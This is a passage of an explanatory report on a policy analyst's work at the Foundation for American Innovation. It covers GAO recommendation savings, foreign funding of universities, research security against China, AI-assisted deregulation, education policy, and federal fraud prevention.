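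On May 12, 2026, GAO published an estimate that its 5,767 open recommendations could save between $132 billion and $251 billion, with a midpoint of about $185 billion. It based the estimate on the results of more than 38,000 closed recommendations, running a simulation 10,000 times and reporting the range that covered the middle 80 per cent of outcomes. These figures are totals for all the open recommendations, not the annual savings that National Review had expected.

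A total like this shows that the problem is large, but it gives Congress little help in choosing what to do first. Estimates for individual recommendations are more useful, and GAO publishes some. In 2026 it listed 24 recommendations that could each be worth $1 billion or more. The largest would have Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pay the same rate for a service whether a hospital department or a doctor's office provides it. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that this would save $156.9 billion over ten years.

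That example supports Lips's view that specific figures are worth having, but it also shows that they don't always lead to action. GAO made the Medicare recommendation about ten years ago, and Congress has not fully acted on it despite having an estimate of its value since at least 2023. Hospitals would lose money from the change, so the obstacle is more likely to be political opposition than a lack of information.

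There is also no clear sign yet that the reports have made Congress or the agencies act faster. GAO had 281 open recommendations to Congress in July 2023 and 277 in April 2026, according to its *Recommendations for Congress* (2026). The financial benefits it recorded fell from $70.4 billion in fiscal 2023 to $62.7 billion in fiscal 2025. Neither comparison is a fair test on its own, because GAO adds recommendations every year and a few big cases can swing the annual total of financial benefits.

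FAI traces both of GAO's May 2026 reports to the 2022 spending and defence bills. The practice did begin with those bills, but GAO produced its 2024 and 2026 savings estimates because Senate appropriators asked again. By 2026 Lips was also proposing changes to GAO.

### Foreign money in universities

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires colleges that receive federal aid to disclose large foreign gifts and contracts. They must report to the Department of Education twice a year on any foreign source that gives or pays them $250,000 or more in a calendar year.

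In late 2022 Lips and Lars Erik Schönander, a technologist at Lincoln Network, published *Foreign Influence in American Higher Education*. They analysed the department's data on these payments and argued that American universities were vulnerable to foreign influence and exploitation, especially from China. They wanted the department to enforce Section 117 more strictly. Schönander also built an online dashboard to show how the department could make the disclosures easier to use.

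Such data can show how much foreign money a university says it received, but not whether the money changed teaching or research. A university that reports nothing may have received nothing or may have broken the law. It is therefore easier to argue for enforcement than to argue that foreign donors have gained influence, and without reliable reporting it is hard to know where to look for that influence.

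In 2024 Lips sent written testimony on the subject to the House appropriations subcommittee that covers education. In its report language, the subcommittee then called for a new Department of Education report on foreign payments and enforcement, and told the department to update its public website. FAI says the language "closely tracks" his testimony. If so, the link is more direct than the one between his research and the GAO act, although report language lacks the force of a statute.

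### From Lincoln Network to FAI

Lincoln Network announced its new name, the Foundation for American Innovation, on April 25, 2023. *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023) explained each word. "Network" had suited a group that held events, but the organisation now had its own research and software teams, and Graves and Johnson thought "Foundation" described it better. "American" was a response to digital authoritarianism abroad and pessimism about technology at home. They chose "Innovation" because they believed innovation had lifted millions of people out of poverty and that the country needed more of it, in government as well as technology.

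The work changed little under the new name. The research team kept its main subjects, including government modernisation and competition with China, and the events continued. The software studio carried on as FAI Labs. Graves remained executive director, Johnson chairman and Lips head of policy.

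## Work at the Foundation for American Innovation, 2023 to 2026

Lips was still head of policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) on December 18, 2024, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q4 2024* (2024). In its update for the first quarter of 2025, FAI called him a senior fellow and named James Wallner as vice president for policy and Robert Bellafiore as managing director for policy. FAI gave no reason for the change in either update.

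Lips had probably been a senior fellow already. In an autumn 2024 Federal News Network radio interview, *Why the U.S. has to get serious about security federally funded research*, host Tom Temin introduced him as a senior fellow and policy director. The Federalist Society's biography also gives him both titles, but it is now out of date, since it still lists him as managing the research team. FAI listed him only as a senior fellow in its update for the second quarter of 2026.

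Much of his writing after the organization was renamed FAI was about China. In August 2023 he urged Congress to restrict federal use of Chinese drones, according to the National Security Institute's list of his articles. From 2024 he wrote more about research security, the effort to keep foreign governments and militaries from exploiting publicly funded research.

### Research security

Lips made his case in *Why is US funding research to help China*, published by Fox News in January 2024. House Republicans were investigating $30 million in federal research money that had gone to a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. The scientist moved to China in 2020 and later helped its AI effort. The National Science Foundation, one of the funders, learned only after awarding a grant that the scientist was working with the Chinese government.

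Lips blamed poor vetting. GAO had just found that the databases used to screen grant applicants lacked information the agencies needed. Treasury officials told GAO that applicants' records had no physical addresses or dates of birth, which made it easy to hide an identity. The government was spending about $200 billion a year on research and development, so even rare vetting failures could involve a lot of money.

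He wanted Congress to make agencies, including intelligence agencies, share what they knew about foreign threats to research, much as it had made them share information about terrorists after 2001. He also supported the DETERRENT Act, a bill the House had passed in December 2023 to make colleges disclose more of their foreign funding.

The UCLA case is good evidence of weak vetting, but weaker evidence for the headline's claim. The scientist received $30 million, but Lips did not say how much of it paid for work that China later used.

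In September 2024, two House committees reported that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had funded over 8,000 papers written jointly with researchers linked to China. Lips told Federal News Network that this was "a partnership essentially", so better computer security would not stop it. He thought agencies should check more carefully whom they were funding and the public should be able to see which foreign governments were paying universities. He said some of those payments were harmless and others were "pernicious".

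Enforcement of disclosure rules during the first Trump administration uncovered more than $6 billion in foreign contributions that universities had not reported, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The U.S. Should Secure Federally Funded Research* (2024). Lips returned to the subject in July 2025 with *Securing American Innovation by Improving Research Security*, a report he wrote with Lars Erik Schönander and Elsa Johnson, a research associate at the foundation who had investigated Chinese espionage at Stanford University.

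The strongest objection is the harm to open science. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) notes that many see free exchange as essential to peer review and replication. Most of the 8,000 papers were presumably open to anyone, including readers in China. A Chinese co-author would still gain earlier access, practical know-how and some influence over what the team studied, but a count of joint papers doesn't show how much any of this helped China's military.

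Security reviews also carry a risk of unfair treatment. GAO examined the five agencies that fund the most outside research and recommended that all five assess whether their safeguards against discrimination in these reviews work. Universities add that they already do a good deal to protect research, and the Association of American Universities points to their export control officers, rules on foreign travel and vetting of visitors.

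These objections apply less to Lips's vetting proposals than to a general ban on working with Chinese scientists, which he did not propose. In the interview he called academic exchange "critical" and said American universities should welcome foreign students. Better records would not affect most collaborations. The DETERRENT Act would go further by lowering the threshold for reporting a foreign payment from $250,000 to $50,000, which means more paperwork for colleges, and by restricting money from certain countries.

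In 2026, Lips asked a House subcommittee to have the State Department evaluate a civics-based screening for student and exchange visas, according to FAI. Such a test could keep out students with no connection to sensitive research, and it seems unlikely to catch a scientist who hides a military affiliation.

The Senate had not acted on the DETERRENT Act by late 2024. COSSA's *House Select Committee on China Holds Hearing on Federal Research Security* reported that in July 2026 the House committee on China was still questioning research officials about security, and that its chairman wanted more guardrails.

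### Using AI to cut regulation

On October 31, 2024, days before the presidential election, FAI published *An Efficiency Agenda for the Executive Branch*, a plan for whoever won. Lips wrote it with the economist Sam Hammond and Thomas Hochman, FAI's director of infrastructure. The federal deficit had reached $1.8 trillion that year, and the government was spending $950 billion on interest, more than on defence.

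The three authors argued that the president could act without waiting for Congress. He could carry out the recommendations of GAO and other watchdogs, remove regulations, and use AI to simplify the government's operations. He could also send Congress proposals to end or reform programmes whose legal authorisation had expired. They expected savings of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Two Harvard economists, Dynan and Elmendorf, found saving money through efficiency appealing but thought it would reduce the deficit only slightly. Lips and his co-authors partly agreed, writing that fixing the country's finances would take legislation, including changes to entitlement programmes and revenue. Savings of $300 billion a year would have covered a sixth of the 2024 deficit, a large share, so the disagreement is mostly about whether efficiency could save that much.

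Donald Trump won the election and soon announced the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project under Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy. Lips published a list of priorities for DOGE's first 100 days in The Hill on November 11, and within the week the Republican-led House Budget Committee promoted the article in *What a Trump-Musk Government Efficiency Department Should Do* (2024).

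Lips based his most specific proposal for AI in government on the example of Ohio, where a 2022 law required agencies to cut regulations by 30 per cent in three years. According to his *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too* (2024), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, officials used an AI tool called Reg Explorer to search the state's rules and expected to remove 5 million words, nearly a third of the total, by mid-2025.

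In City Journal's *Ohio Is Using AI to Cut Red Tape. DOGE Should, Too*, Lips urged Trump to order every federal department to begin a similar review, building on a pilot project at the Department of Health and Human Services. The article's more ambitious proposal was for agencies to use AI to look for regulations that went beyond what Congress had authorised and might therefore fail in court.

AI is well suited to the first job because nobody can read the entire federal code. It has grown from about 10,000 pages in 1950 to more than 180,000, according to the Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2025). Husted had led Ohio's project as lieutenant governor, and in March 2025 he introduced a Senate bill to try the same approach on federal rules. His office put Ohio's savings at $44 million.

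The number of words deleted is a poor measure of success, though. Repealing an obsolete rule that nobody enforces shortens the code without saving much money, while one sentence in another rule may cost an industry millions or keep its workers safe. Software can find candidates for repeal, but somebody still has to judge what each rule does.

The search for unlawful rules is harder still, because a court may disagree with the agency, and finding such rules faster would not shorten the lawsuits. In 2025 the White House's regulatory review office issued a memo offering agencies a quick way to repeal rules they considered unlawful. Ballotpedia's *OIRA issues new memo on deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning that practically any repeal made this way would "come under immediate legal challenge".

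By the third quarter of 2025, DOGE had built a tool to identify regulations that the law no longer required. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q3 2025* (2025) presented this as progress on what Lips had recommended. A Stanford team has taken a narrower approach. It used AI to search 500 million words of state law for outdated provisions, such as old reporting requirements, and is helping states and cities remove them, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). Reporting requirements like these seem a sensible place to start, since dropping one is less likely to hurt anybody than dropping a safety rule.

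### Education research and the AI workforce

Lips also returned to education, his first subject. In late 2024 he and Bellafiore published a plan for federal education research and development. They argued that because education was becoming less centralised, researchers should give parents and teachers the information they need to make decisions. This fits his support for education savings accounts, since parents who control the money need to know what is worth buying.

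A second paper, in early 2025, was about how state policymakers, school leaders and parents could use research. It dealt with an obvious weakness of the first plan, that better federal research does little for pupils if schools ignore it.

In July 2025 the two men wrote about AI in *Preparing American Students and Workers for the AI Workforce Transformation*. They argued that the country's schools, colleges and job training programmes were not designed for a labour market disrupted by AI, and recommended ways the Trump administration could help them adapt, according to FAI.

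The administration had already started this work in April 2025, when Trump signed one executive order to bring AI into schools and train teachers to use it, and another to expand apprenticeships and training in skilled trades. *Promises and Progress*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes both orders.

Preparing people for AI is hard because nobody knows exactly which jobs it will change, or when. A two-year course can be out of date before a student finishes it. In its AI plan, the administration told the Department of Labor to set up a research hub on AI and employment, and Sam Manning, another FAI fellow, proposed ways for the hub to collect data and update its analysis often, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q4 2025* (2025). The uncertainty is a reason to favour general skills and short courses over long training for a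 single occupation, but it is not a good reason to leave schools as they are.

By 2026 Lips was also interested in the most able pupils. He asked appropriators to have the National Science Foundation promote advanced talent in science and mathematics. In an article for the Alliance for Learning Innovation, he called for a "science of advanced education."

His work on AI is about how the government should use it, how schools should prepare for it and how to keep China from benefiting from American research on it. Neither FAI's biography of Lips nor its summaries of his recent work mention AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of his colleagues write about those risks. Hammond, for instance, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that the government must act quickly to monitor the capabilities of the most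 advanced systems.

### The efficiency agenda for Congress

In 2024, Lips and his co-authors assigned the urgent responsibility to the president. After a year of DOGE, he wrote that executive action was "not enough". In *An Efficiency Agenda for Congress*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published on January 21, 2026, he set out what lawmakers should do.

| What Congress should do | Evidence Lips cited |
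|---|---|
| Strengthen financial controls | Fraud losses of $233 billion to $521 billion a year; at least $162 billion in improper payments in 2024 |
| Cancel money that agencies don't need | $1.6 trillion that agencies had not yet committed in 2025 |
| Prevent fraud in federal programmes that states run | Over $100 billion reportedly lost from unemployment insurance during the pandemic |
| Use AI to simplify rules and operations | Reviews of regulations by states and cities |
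| Replace old computer systems | About 80 per cent of a budget of more than $100 billion goes on operations and maintenance |
| Make civil servants more accountable | $360 billion a year spent on more than two million employees |
| Act on watchdogs' recommendations | More than 18,000 open recommendations from GAO and inspectors general |

Most of these figures show how much money is involved but give little indication of how much Congress could save. The $1.6 trillion is the clearest case. Lips wrote that much of it could go back to the Treasury, but the two examples in his summary, unspent COVID-19 relief and broadband grants that states had not applied for, total about $43 billion, less than 3 per cent of the full amount. Agencies will need some of the rest for projects that Congress still wants. Cancelling a balance also saves money only once, while the government runs a deficit every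 year.

Several of the figures overlap, so adding them would count some dollars more than once. Some improper payments are fraud, and some of GAO's open recommendations are about preventing both. The fraud range is an estimate of losses, and preventing all of them would be impossible at any reasonable cost.

Lips acknowledged that correcting the country's finances would require cuts to major benefit programmes or large tax increases, and presented efficiency as the part on which both parties might agree. Some of his ideas were already before Congress. In late 2025, Senator Joni Ernst introduced a bill to take back $65.5 billion in unspent COVID-19 money and another, with Senator Ted Cruz, to recover unspent broadband funds.

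### Reforming GAO

The last item on Lips's list was watchdogs' recommendations, but by then he was equally concerned about the Government Accountability Office (GAO) itself. In mid-2025 he wrote an article for The Hill titled *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office, not Gut It*. In early 2026 he and Soren Dayton, FAI's director of American governance policy, published a longer plan, *Reforming GAO for the Twenty-First Century*. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), GAO was facing growing political opposition, and Lips and Dayton thought its impact was declining.

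The position of comptroller general, who leads GAO, was vacant at the time. Each comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, so the chance to choose one is rare. Lips and Dayton urged Congress to make the nomination a priority and to examine how GAO was working during the transition.

Lawmakers have moved towards FAI's earlier request for deadlines. In the report accompanying its fiscal 2027 spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee expressed interest in a pilot project in which GAO would set timeframes for its recommendations, according to FAI. The committee also directed GAO to do more to combat waste and fraud.

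A deadline would mainly help Congress, because a committee could call in the officials who missed it and ask why. GAO might set easy dates or avoid difficult recommendations to make its record look better, and a pilot would be an inexpensive way to find out whether it does.

### Checking payments before they go out

Lips's other main subject in 2026 was fraud in federally funded programmes that states run. The federal government provides about $1 trillion a year, a third of what states spend. A state that loses federal money to fraud doesn't bear the full loss, so it has less reason to spend its own money on prevention. Recovering a payment is also much harder than stopping it, particularly if the recipient used a stolen identity.

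Lips recommended wider use of Do Not Pay, a Treasury Department service that lets officials check a recipient against government databases, such as death records, before paying them. In early 2026 he called on governors to lead a national crackdown on fraud, then published *More States Should Use This Tool to Prevent Fraud* in City Journal. He also asked appropriators to require new reports from the Treasury and the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general, on how Congress could reduce fraud.

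The Trump administration then proposed a rule that would require states to screen beneficiaries before paying them, using Do Not Pay or a similar check, according to FAI. Lips had asked governors to adopt the tool, whereas a requirement would also cover states whose governors have shown no interest. However, those states would have to connect old computer systems to the new checks.

Such checks work best on simple cases, such as payments to people who have died. They help less when a real, living person lies about their income. If a database wrongly lists a living person as dead, that person could lose a benefit they depend on while officials sort out the mistake. A fair system would investigate a match before cutting anyone off, and would offer a quick way to appeal.
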